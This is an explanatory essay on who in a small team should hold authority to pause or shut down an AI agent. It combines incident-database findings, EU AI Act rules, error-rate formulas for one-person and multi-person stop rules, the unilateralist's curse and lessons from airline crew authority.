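# Who in a small team should hold authority to shut down a trusted AI system

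## What shutting down an AI agent involves, and what authority to do it means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, as well as producing text. It can send emails, pay out money or change records, often working through many steps with little supervision. Small teams now give agents work that an employee would otherwise do, and someone on the team has to be able to stop an agent when it goes wrong. That authority could belong to one person, to two people acting together, or to everyone on the team.

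An imaginary company of five people sells goods online. It has a founder, an engineer who built its AI agent, two operators who handle the cases the agent passes to them, and a finance manager who works two days a week. The agent answers customers, issues refunds and edits the customer database. It has done this well for months, and the team has stopped checking most of its work. One Tuesday an operator notices that the agent has refunded the same order twice, then does a quick search and finds four more double refunds. The founder is on a flight, and the finance manager will not be in until Thursday.

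### Override, pause, shutdown and restart

The operator's mildest option is an override, which replaces or cancels one of the agent's decisions while the agent keeps running. Here, the operator would cancel the latest refund. This causes almost no disruption, but it does not fix the cause of the double refunds. A pause halts the agent temporarily but keeps its state (its open conversations, memory and logins), so that someone can resume it quickly. Customers wait an hour for an answer. A shutdown ends the agent's operation and withdraws its access, so that it does not resume unless someone restarts it. Here, that would mean revoking the agent's payment service key, database login and access to the support mailbox, after which the operators would have to answer every message by hand.

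Restarting an agent is a separate decision, because somebody has to judge that the fault has gone. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) describes a much larger restart. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had objected to a method of bypassing safeguards. Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked this method. Perez observes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged reopening.

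Shutting down an agent also takes more than one step, because it runs across several machines that often belong to different firms. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model that generates its instructions, the interfaces through which it reaches tools and services, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Halting it at any one of these is only a partial shutdown. If the engineer cuts off the payment tool, the program may retry or find another route. If the model's maker stops the model from answering, the program can still carry out instructions already received. The five-person company controls only the interfaces and perhaps the program's server, and the rest belongs to its suppliers.

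The model only emits a request, such as a request to pay a refund, and conventional software then carries it out. Revoking a credential therefore blocks the action whatever the model produces. However, halting the agent at any site does not reverse the five double refunds already paid, the emails already sent or the database entries already changed.

### Authority, capability and who holds them

Stop authority is the recognised right to order a pause or shutdown without first asking permission. Stop capability is having the accounts, passwords, controls and knowledge needed to carry it out. Often, different people have the authority and the capability. In the example company, the founder has undisputed authority but may never have logged in to the server. The engineer has every password. The finance manager can freeze the payment account, which would stop the refunds, but the agent would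 keep editing the database. The operators read the agent's conversations all day and can cancel single refunds, but nobody has told them whether they may do more.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, holds that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it. An operator whose job description includes "supervising the agent" but who has no means of pausing it is in that position. The engineer may have the opposite problem if they can shut the agent down in a minute but expect the founder to be angry about the lost sales, which leaves their authority to do it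 in doubt.

Under a flat allocation, all five team members hold stop authority, including the finance manager, who sees little of the agent's work apart from the bank statement. Under a hierarchical allocation, one designated person decides and the others may only recommend. If that person is the founder, the operator on Tuesday can only message the founder, who is on a plane. A two-person rule, which requires two people to agree to an action, lies between these. The arrangements fail in different ways. A missed stop is a failure to stop the system when someone should have, and a false stop is stopping it when it should have kept running.

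These labels describe only authority. If all five members may order a shutdown but only the engineer knows how to perform one, authority is flat but shutdown still depends on one person. A team can also combine arrangements, for example by letting anyone pause the agent but reserving shutdown for the founder. Different people may handle different steps of a stop: noticing the fault, reporting it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and later restarting the agent. Gaube and colleagues accept that organisations may distribute oversight among several people, but insist that somebody must assign it explicitly, because it does not arise by itself. This requirement applies equally to flat and hierarchical teams. A flat team meets it only if all five members have been told they can stop the agent and know how to do so.

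### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a means of stopping is as much an institution as a device, and that its designers must answer four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Perez developed these questions for lawmakers, drawing on machines as different as escalators and railways, so applying them to a team of five goes beyond their original purpose. They are useful there because a rule like "the founder decides" specifies only who may stop the system and leaves the other three questions open.

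Asking what can be stopped would show the company whether it can switch off refunds while leaving customer messages running, which would make a stop far less disruptive. The choice between flat, hierarchical and two-person arrangements determines who may stop the agent. The question of evidence is how many errors justify a stop. One double refund might be a glitch, and five in a morning probably are not, but unless the team has agreed on a number beforehand, the operator has to argue the point while the refunds continue.

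Deciding who may stop the agent is separate from deciding whose knowledge counts as grounds for stopping it, though the two are easy to confuse. The operators know what customers are complaining about, the engineer can read the logs, and the finance manager would spot missing money first. A founder with sole authority might act on an operator's report alone or wait for the engineer to confirm it. The founder's formal authority is the same either way, but the agent runs for longer if the founder waits.

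According to Perez, AI agents do badly on all four questions. Several firms can each halt part of the system, but none can halt all of it. The firm that runs the system largely decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and knowledge of the harm is split among the developer, deployer and user.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez also examined what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. When the models disagreed, Perez settled the case personally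 or by rules registered before the full set of disagreements was resolved. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew or suspended it | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government agency or executive ordered a halt | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 2.8% |
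| A technical cutoff inside the system fired | 32 | 2.6% |
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |

In the study, built-in technical cutoffs, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop. Organisations made most of the other stops, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of it starting to post racist messages. The study's categories don't record who within an organisation made the decision, such as whether it was one manager at Microsoft or a whole team, so the study cannot show which way of assigning authority works better.

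Perez found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them (35%), someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing. In 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to compel their use. In the remaining 126, someone would still have had to build the technology.

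The balance reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with limited supervision. The missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 agentic incidents in the group of 632. Only 6 of those 30 involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots, so the finding may not apply to the five-person company. Agentic systems were also stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic ones, and Perez does not claim to know why.

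For a small team, the most relevant figure is probably the 340 stops that were available but unused. A company that runs its own agent can switch it off without permission from a court or regulator, so most of the stops it misses will be of this kind. The coding is also weakest for this category. When an operator could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to do so, a coder could reasonably call the stop either available or missing, and the two models coded this differently in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted such cases as available.

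The 80% figure also comes from a database that includes only things that went wrong and that someone reported. A team that notices double refunds and pauses its agent five minutes later will rarely appear in it, so the figure does not measure how often people fail to stop misbehaving AI in general. The count also depends on the definition of a stop, which draws a distinction that is hard to see from outside. Perez's rules count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one running into a child, because the harm there was already complete.

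Using language models to code the incidents made it possible to cover every eligible one, but made the coding less reliable. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen deliberately from the harder ones, and changed the coding of 5. The finding that most incidents had no stop holds up well, since this was true of 82.6% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain. Perez's rules classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps by convention, and reversing only the disputed cases settled by that convention would cut the legal share from 80% to as little as 68%. The ratings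 of autonomy, on which the findings about agents rest, were among the least reliable.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is one of the few laws with a rule about stopping an AI system while it runs. The rule covers only "high-risk" systems and divides the work between the provider, roughly the builder, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a system whose overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking) and disregard or reverse its output. Article 14(4)(e) adds that they must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. The Act thus treats overriding an output and stopping the system as separate powers, and the provider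 must make both possible.

The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the authorities.

The duty to suspend falls on the deployer as an organisation, and neither article specifies who inside it gives the order. The word "authority" in Article 26 is a clue, as is an explanatory recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which describes an overseer making informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene" or stop the system. An overseer who has to ask the founder before every pause fits that wording poorly. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise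 its own resources, so a company could name one overseer or several. The Act does require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, distinguishes control, the ability to intervene in a system's operation, from command, which includes deciding whether to use the system at all. A small firm could give operators control and keep command for the founder.

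Perez finds further gaps in the Act. It has no rule on who may return a system to service, or on what evidence. The test for suspending use depends on the provider's instructions, and the deployer has no independent way to discover risks.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the timetable after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Providers' and deployers' duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue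 AI models* (2026). The bill therefore concerns government power over companies, not authority within a team.

The example company's agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses the rules cover, while this agent only answers customers and pays refunds. That could change if the founder also let it assess which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The company would then have the duties of both builder and user, because the definition of a provider given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name. Its engineer would be writing the instructions that the operators had to follow in judging whether to stop the agent.

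## How the number of people who can stop the system changes the errors a team makes

If more people can stop an agent, somebody is more likely to stop it when it is faulty, but also when it is working properly. The size of both effects depends on how many people can act and how many of them have to agree.

Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for industrial plants face the same two errors. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, divide the failures into not acting when needed and acting when not needed. A plant often has several sensors, and its designers choose how many must report danger before it shuts down. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists the common choices as one out of one, one out of two, two out of two and two out of three. Designers weigh the safety they need against the cost of needless shutdowns.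 The same arithmetic is a reasonable starting point for a team, although people are less predictable than sensors.

### The error formulas

Suppose each person independently notices a real fault in the agent in time with probability p, and independently raises a false alarm in a fault-free week with probability f. If only one person can stop the agent, that person catches a share p of real faults and makes a false stop in a share f of fault-free weeks.

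Suppose each person independently catches a fault with probability p and raises a false alarm with probability f. If any one of n people can stop the agent, the team misses a fault only when all n people miss it, so its chance of catching a fault is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Its chance of a false stop is likewise 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If two named people must agree, these chances are p² and f². *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general formula for any k of n people. The chance of catching a fault is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Replacing p with f gives the chance of a false stop.

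For the five-person company, we assume p = 0.6 and f = 0.02 per week, both invented for illustration. In the table, x is p for caught faults and f for false stops.

| Who can stop the agent | Formula | Real faults caught | False stops per fault-free week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | x | 60% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 1 − (1 − x)⁵ | 99.0% | 9.6% |
| Two named people who must agree | x² | 36% | 0.04% |
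| Any two of three | 3x²(1 − x) + x³ | 64.8% | 0.12% |
| Any two of five | 1 − (1 − x)⁵ − 5x(1 − x)⁴ | 91.3% | 0.4% |

Under the "any one of five" rule, all five people miss a fault with probability 0.4⁵ = 0.01024, so the team catches it with probability 0.98976. All five avoid a false alarm with probability 0.98⁵ = 0.90392, so the team raises one with probability 0.09608. Under the "any two of five" rule, the cases in which exactly one person speaks up no longer stop the system. These have probability 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.0768 when there is a fault and 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.09224 when there is none. Subtracting them gives a probability of 0.91296 for catching a fault and 0.00384 for a false alarm.

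When two people must agree to stop the system, the company may catch more or fewer faults than it would with a single holder, depending on how many people are eligible. On these assumptions, it misses almost two thirds of faults if the two people are named in advance. If any two of five can stop the system, it catches more faults than it would with a single holder and makes fewer false stops. Any two of three is also better than a single holder on both counts, though it catches only slightly more faults.

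### What each error costs

Choosing between "any one of five" and "any two of five" requires a view on what the errors cost. Let M be the cost of a missed stop and F the cost of a false stop, and suppose there is a 1% chance each week that a real fault arises. The expected weekly cost is then:

0.01 × (share of faults missed) × M + 0.99 × (chance of a false stop) × F

Moving from one holder to "any one of five" catches more faults, which reduces the expected loss from missed stops by 0.01 × (0.98976 − 0.6) × M = 0.0038976M. It also causes more false stops, which increases the expected loss from them by 0.99 × (0.09608 − 0.02) × F = 0.07532F. The change is worthwhile when M is more than 0.07532 ÷ 0.0038976 = 19.3 times F. Moving from "any two of five" to "any one of five" reduces the loss from missed stops by 0.01 × 0.0768 × M = 0.000768M and increases the loss from false stops by 0.99 × 0.09224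 × F = 0.09131F, so it is worthwhile only when a missed stop is more than about 119 times as bad as a false one.

Both thresholds depend heavily on how reliable the agent is. If the weekly chance of a fault were 5%, as it might be for a newly installed agent, the thresholds would fall to about 3.7 and 23. At 0.1%, they would rise to about 195 and 1,200. A team that trusts its agent too much will therefore make it too hard to stop, even if the team calculates the thresholds correctly.

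With each person raising a false alarm about once a year, the company would have about five false stops a year under "any one of five", one a year with a single holder, and one every five years under "any two of five". A 1% weekly chance of a fault means real faults would arise about once every two years, so roughly nine in ten stops under "any one of five" would be false. A founder who sees that many needless stops may start to ignore them.

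The threshold of 119 is so high because a lone alarm is weak evidence when five people are watching. Exactly one of the five raises an alarm in 7.7% of faulty weeks and 9.2% of fault-free weeks. One alarm and four silences therefore lower the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.8%, while two alarms raise it to 38%. Sah and Stiglitz find the best k in a similar way, by asking whether a decision backed by exactly k people is worth taking.

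However, colleagues' silence is evidence against a fault only if they have checked the agent. If nobody else has checked it, one alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 23%. The operator who finds double refunds should therefore ask whether any colleagues have checked the refunds before taking their silence as reassurance.

### Sah and Stiglitz on hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz developed this approach to compare market economies with bureaucracies. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they study organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. The 1985 working version describes two extreme designs. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can accept a project independently, so one firm can accept a project that the other has rejected. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards the projects it likes to a higher bureau, which must also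 approve them.

If two evaluators each accept a project with probability p, a polyarchy, where either can accept it, does so with probability p(2 − p), and a hierarchy, where both must, does so with probability p². A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the evaluators disagree, so the two designs differ only in how they handle mixed reviews. If two people at the example company watch the agent and the "project" is stopping it, they disagree in 48% of faulty weeks and 3.9% of fault-free weeks. Letting either of them stop it is better than requiring both when a missed stop does more than about eight times as much harm as a false one.

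Their "hierarchy" requires approval at every level, so it differs slightly from the hierarchical allocation in which one designated person decides. The two are the same when the person who decides never looks at the agent. If the founder acts only on what an operator reports, the team stops the agent only if the operator notices the fault and the founder agrees.

The labels also swap if the project is letting the agent continue, because a rule that anyone may stop it is then a rule that everyone must consent to its running. Sah and Stiglitz prove this equivalence in the working version, but point out that the two rules can need different amounts of communication. If one person can veto a project, that person has to tell the others. At the company, if an operator pauses the agent without telling anyone, a colleague may assume it crashed and resume it.

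Sah and Stiglitz also count the cost of evaluation. Five people watching an agent use more labour than one, even if they find nothing. A second person who looks only after the first has raised an alarm adds very little labour. With the company's numbers, a single watcher would raise an alarm in 2.6% of weeks, so the second person would look once or twice a year on average. However, the second person would never see the faults that the first one misses.

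### Where the assumptions fail

#### Shared dashboards

The formulas treat the five people's errors as independent, but all five may rely on the same dashboard. Suppose it displays a real fault 75% of the time, and each person notices what it displays 80% of the time. Each person still catches 60% of faults, but under "any one of five" the team now catches only 75%, because nobody can notice what the dashboard leaves out. If a misleading spike appears in 2.5% of fault-free weeks and fools each person 80% of the time, false stops under "any one of five" fall from 9.6% to 2.5%. "Any two of five" gives almost identical figures, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters.

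The same pattern occurs in plant safety systems, where shared causes of failure make a one-out-of-two arrangement worse at responding to danger but reduce its false trips, according to a support note from the safety company exida. The note's formula for failures to respond squares the term for independent faults, because both channels must fail, but not the term for shared faults. A company using the agent would gain less from adding a sixth person to the same dashboard than from having the finance manager check refunds against the bank statement, because the bank's records do not come from the agent.

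#### Absence and delay

Most small teams do not have five people watching at every hour. If each person is available only half the time, independently of the others, p falls to 0.3 and f to 0.01. "Any one of five" then catches 83% of faults and "any two of five" only 47%. The cost ratio above which "any one" is better drops from 119 to about 13. When only one person is on duty, a rule that requires two people catches no faults until a second person responds.

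Finding that second person also takes time. Sah and Stiglitz note that evaluating a project in sequence causes more delay than evaluating it simultaneously, and that hierarchies lose the most if losses from delay rise with the length of the chain. A faulty agent keeps doing damage while the team waits for a decision. If the founder agrees to a stop after a three-hour flight, the formula counts the fault as caught, but the company has paid double refunds for three more hours.

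#### Confirming a fault is easier than noticing it

The 36% figure for two named people applies only if each must discover the fault alone. In practice, the operator can show a colleague the five duplicate payments. Suppose anyone may raise an alarm, and a colleague who checks the evidence confirms 95% of real faults and 20% of false alarms. The team would catch 0.98976 × 0.95 = 94% of faults, with false stops in 0.09608 × 0.2 = 1.9% of fault-free weeks. These confirmation rates are also invented, but they show how much better a two-person rule works when only one person has to notice the problem.

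*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which applies Sah and Stiglitz's ideas to decisions shared between people and machines, cites Christensen and Knudsen's more general work on such mixed designs, which fall between hierarchy and polyarchy. These designs can achieve combinations of error rates that neither pure form can, but they require consulting more people.

#### People behave differently under different rules

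Changing the rule may also change p and f, as Sah and Stiglitz predicted in the working version of their paper. An evaluator in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck an acceptance, so they demand stronger evidence than an evaluator in a hierarchy. In a worked example with equal gains and losses, this adjustment makes polyarchy the better design whenever good projects are in the minority. When error rates are fixed, a shortage of good projects counts against polyarchy instead. Weeks that justify a stop correspond to good projects, and with a reliable agent they are in the minority. But the example also assumes a particular distribution of errors, and missed stops and false stops rarely do equal harm.

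In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke used ten experiments to test whether people vote differently when their group needs more yes votes to act. In the first, 140 business students played partners in venture capital firms and voted on whether to invest in nine start-ups. They voted yes to an average of 2.86 start-ups when one yes vote was enough to invest, and 3.89 when the firm needed two. The effect persisted in groups of three and six, and was weaker when the group talked before voting.

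In one of the later experiments, people could block an investment, which is closer to stopping an agent. They were less willing to vote no when their vote alone could block it. On average, participants approved 5.26 of the nine start-ups when one no vote was enough to block, and 4.66 when blocking took three. If the same holds for AI agents, the flat rule will produce fewer false stops than the formula predicts, and more missed ones. For example, if caution lowered p from 0.6 to 0.45 and f from 0.02 to 0.01, "any one of five" would catch 95% of faults and make false stops in 4.9% of fault-free weeks. Nobody in these experiments was watching a running system, so the size of the effect may be different for AI agents.

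People can also make less effort when they share responsibility. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who monitored automation jointly and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. A drop of that size would also reduce p to 0.45, but false alarms would not fall to compensate. "Any one of five" would still catch 95% of faults, while "any two of five" would catch 74%.

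Security researchers have asked whether such effects could make extra watchers harmful. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security, through errors that affect every guard at once and through shirking. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three proposed mechanisms. In the formal model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, free-riding can also make a system with more watchers less reliable.

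At the company, shirking alone would make five watchers catch fewer faults than one attentive holder only if it cut each person's chance of noticing a fault from 60% to below 17%. If the watchers also shared blind spots, less shirking would be enough.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general hazard of letting any one member of a group act alone. Suppose several people want what is best for everyone, and each can launch the same project without the others' consent. They estimate its value with some error, and the most optimistic person decides the outcome. Bad projects therefore go ahead too often, even if the estimates are right on average. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done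 the same. The rabbits became a notorious pest.

In this model, each person estimates a project's true value V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The chance that at least one of N people launches a harmful project is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1, one person would wrongly launch it 16% of the time, and at least one of five people would do so 58% of the time.

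The curse also applies in reverse, when any one person can spoil something that requires everyone's cooperation. Under a flat rule for stopping the agent, it keeps running only if all five people leave it alone, so the most pessimistic person decides whether it stops. With the company's numbers, this raises false stops from 2% to 9.6%. If anyone may also restart the agent, the most optimistic person decides when it comes back.

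Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such situations become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before acting. This may be slow, and people may still disagree afterwards.
- Each person can ask what the project would be worth if they were the only one in favour of it, and act only if it still looks good. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for a single person to 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.
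- People can keep their own opinions but defer in what they do, to an existing institution, a majority vote or one designated person. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though not that person's own mistakes.

Letting the founder decide works like the tallest-person rule, except that the founder may know more about the business. The company's threshold of 119 comes from the same reasoning as the second remedy, since it is a measure of how bad a missed stop must be to justify a lone objector acting when four colleagues have looked and seen nothing wrong.

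In Bostrom and colleagues' five-person model, majority voting does nearly as well as if everyone knew the project's true value. It would do much worse at the company. Requiring three of five people to agree before stopping the agent would almost never lead to a false stop, but it would catch only 68% of faults. In the model, everyone considers the project and is as likely to overestimate its value as to underestimate it. But people watching an agent are much more likely to overlook a fault than to imagine one, so counting silence as a vote to continue biases the decision towards leaving the agent on.

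### When the curse applies to a reversible pause

Bostrom and colleagues write that the curse is more severe for irreversible acts and milder for acts that people can undo. Undoing a mistake still uses resources, some harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake, and people who disagree may keep reversing each other's decisions.

Reversibility lowers F in the cost calculation. Suppose a missed fault would cost the company €10,000 and a needless one-hour pause €50. The ratio is 200, which is above the threshold of 119, so anyone should be able to pause the agent. A needless shutdown might cost €1,000, because the operators would spend a day answering customers by hand while the engineer restored the agent's access. The ratio is then 10, and "any two of five" has the lowest expected cost of the arrangements in the table, at about €13 a week, compared with €60 for one holder and €96 for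 "any one of five". The same company can therefore sensibly let any one person pause the agent but require two people to shut it down, provided a pause stops the damage.

A pause also gives the other four people time to look. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages are designed to detect dangers. An operator can similarly pause on modest evidence if somebody will review the decision promptly. But if the founder is unreachable until evening and nobody else may resume the agent, an hour's pause becomes a day's outage and is nearly as disruptive as a shutdown. A pause is also harder to reverse if it interrupts the agent halfway through a task, such as moving customer records between databases.

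Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no protections, particularly for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. This is a reason to be cautious about launching things. Once an agent is running, however, a rare disaster would more likely come from leaving it on, so the same concern raises M and favours letting any one person pause the agent.

Critics doubt that the curse is much of a problem in practice. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has mostly been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed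 ones. They also suggest that the curse may bring a group closer to the right amount of independent action where other pressures already discourage it.

If people already avoid stopping the agent because they fear, for example, the founder's anger over lost sales, asking them to hold back further would make missed stops more common. The case for conformity is stronger in a team whose members pause the agent at every odd reply.

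## What air crews do: the captain's command and the right to call a stop

Airlines have worked on a version of the five-person company's problem for more than forty years. One captain commands each aircraft, but a junior pilot may be first to see that the crew should break off a landing or takeoff. Airlines have kept the captain in charge and trained everyone else to speak up, and some also let the junior pilot order certain stops.

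### From United 173 to crew resource management

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 had landing gear trouble on its way into Portland, Oregon. The crew circled near the airport for about an hour, working on the fault and preparing the passengers for an emergency landing, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed. Ten of the 189 people on board died. In *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, attributed the crash to the captain, who did not properly monitor the fuel or respond when the crew mentioned it. The NTSB found that the other two crew members contributed because they either did not grasp how serious the shortage was or did not get their concern across.

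A similar silence had preceded a far worse accident at Tenerife the year before, a collision that killed 583 people. A KLM captain began a takeoff without clearance. His first officer and flight engineer knew this but could not convey their concern, according to *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority.

After the Portland crash, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to press airlines to train crews in "flight deck resource management". The recommendation, reproduced in FAA records, emphasised participative management for captains and assertiveness training for the rest of the crew. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began the first comprehensive US programme in 1981. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes how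 United's programme borrowed from corporate management courses. Pilots attended seminars and diagnosed their own management style, and some dismissed early courses of this kind as "charm school". Later courses dealt more with flying, including how to brief a crew and how to break a chain of errors before it causes an accident.

This training is now called crew resource management (CRM), and the law requires it for pilots and cabin crew. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) lists its main subjects as communication, leadership, teamwork, decision making, workload and situational awareness.

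CRM kept the captain in command. CASA says CRM aims to make the flight deck more democratic, but insists that a crew needs a command structure, because decisions may come late or priorities may slip if nobody is ultimately in charge. The captain therefore remains responsible for the flight even when the first officer is flying, and the first officer must be able and confident enough to challenge the captain. In the terms used for the example company, CRM improves noticing and speaking up while leaving most of the deciding with one person.

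### Steep, shallow and reversed gradients

Trainers use the term "authority gradient" for the difference in perceived power between a leader and the rest of the team. It depends on rank, but also on age, experience, confidence and personality, all of which affect who feels able to contradict whom.

In a steep gradient, a dominant leader works with someone who dares not object. Albright (2025), a retired US Air Force pilot who writes about flight safety, retells the story of a new Pan Am first officer. In 1971, the first officer asked at 600 feet whether the captain wanted the landing gear down. The captain swore at him, then ordered it down, and the first officer laughed. Three days later the chief pilot told him to keep his mouth shut if he wanted to keep his job. Later that year the same captain crashed a cargo aircraft short of the runway at Guam, killing all four crew.

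A steep authority gradient can also stop people from using a control within their reach. In January 2003, the driver of a passenger train south of Sydney had a heart attack, the train left the track at high speed, and seven people died. The guard had an emergency brake but did not use it. CASA reports that investigators blamed this partly on a steep authority gradient between drivers and guards, and that many guards testified that they feared reprisals for questioning a driver. The railway had also failed to refresh guards' instructions on what to do in a runaway. The guard was able to stop the train, but years of deference had made the authority to do so doubtful.

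With a shallow, or flat, gradient, the two people have roughly equal standing. Many textbooks recommend this, but CASA warns that equals may be slow to point out each other's mistakes for fear of causing offence. Albright adds that each may assume the other has done a job. Two easygoing colleagues of Albright's once landed in Africa and found too little fuel there for the next leg, because each thought the other had arranged it.

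A gradient is reversed when the junior person dominates. In 1990, a Northwest Airlines captain returned from six years' leave to a new employer and an unfamiliar airport. The first officer, who was still on probation, exaggerated his record and won the captain's confidence. The captain followed his lead in poor visibility, and their aircraft was destroyed on the ground. Several people died. The example company could have the same problem if the founder holds sole authority to stop the agent but always defers to the engineer who built it.

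Small flight departments, such as the two or three pilots who fly a company's private jet, are prone to all of these. In Aviation Week's *Being a Better Captain, Part 2*, also by Albright, the steep version arises when the captain is also the manager who sets the other pilot's pay or decides whether to keep them. The opposite danger comes from friendship, which may lead a captain in a small, settled group to avoid unpopular decisions, such as diverting to another airport when the first officer wants to get home for a child's baseball game.

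Command is most awkward when the captain's boss is flying as first officer. If a mechanic takes a question to the boss out of habit and the boss answers it, the captain loses authority before the flight begins. In the same way, a founder who gives an operator authority to shut down the agent would undermine the operator by answering the engineer's messages about whether to do so.

In 2014, a Gulfstream jet ran off a runway at more than 150 knots, killing both pilots. The two made up their entire flight department and took turns as captain, though one was nominally the other's boss. Albright thinks they had come to fly as equals and that neither would challenge the other as they began skipping checklists, including the check of the flight controls before takeoff. This is one pilot's interpretation of one accident, but it suggests that giving two people equal authority is a weak safeguard if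 they have developed the same habits.

Albright recommends an authority gradient slightly steeper than flat, in which the captain has the final say but asks for views when there is time and explains any decision to overrule them. Albright bases this preference on experience and selected accidents, not measurements.

### Who may reject a takeoff

Two pilots sometimes have only a second or two to abandon a takeoff, so airlines must settle beforehand who may give the order. In a 2019 article on Code7700, Albright's website, the arrangements fall into three groups:

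- Only the captain may decide, and the first officer may only announce the problem. Many major airlines use this rule.
- The captain may always reject the takeoff, and the first officer may do so only when flying the aircraft. Some airlines and many regional carriers use it.
- Either pilot may call "abort", and the other must comply. A few airlines use this rule, and it prevails in business aviation departments with highly experienced pilots.

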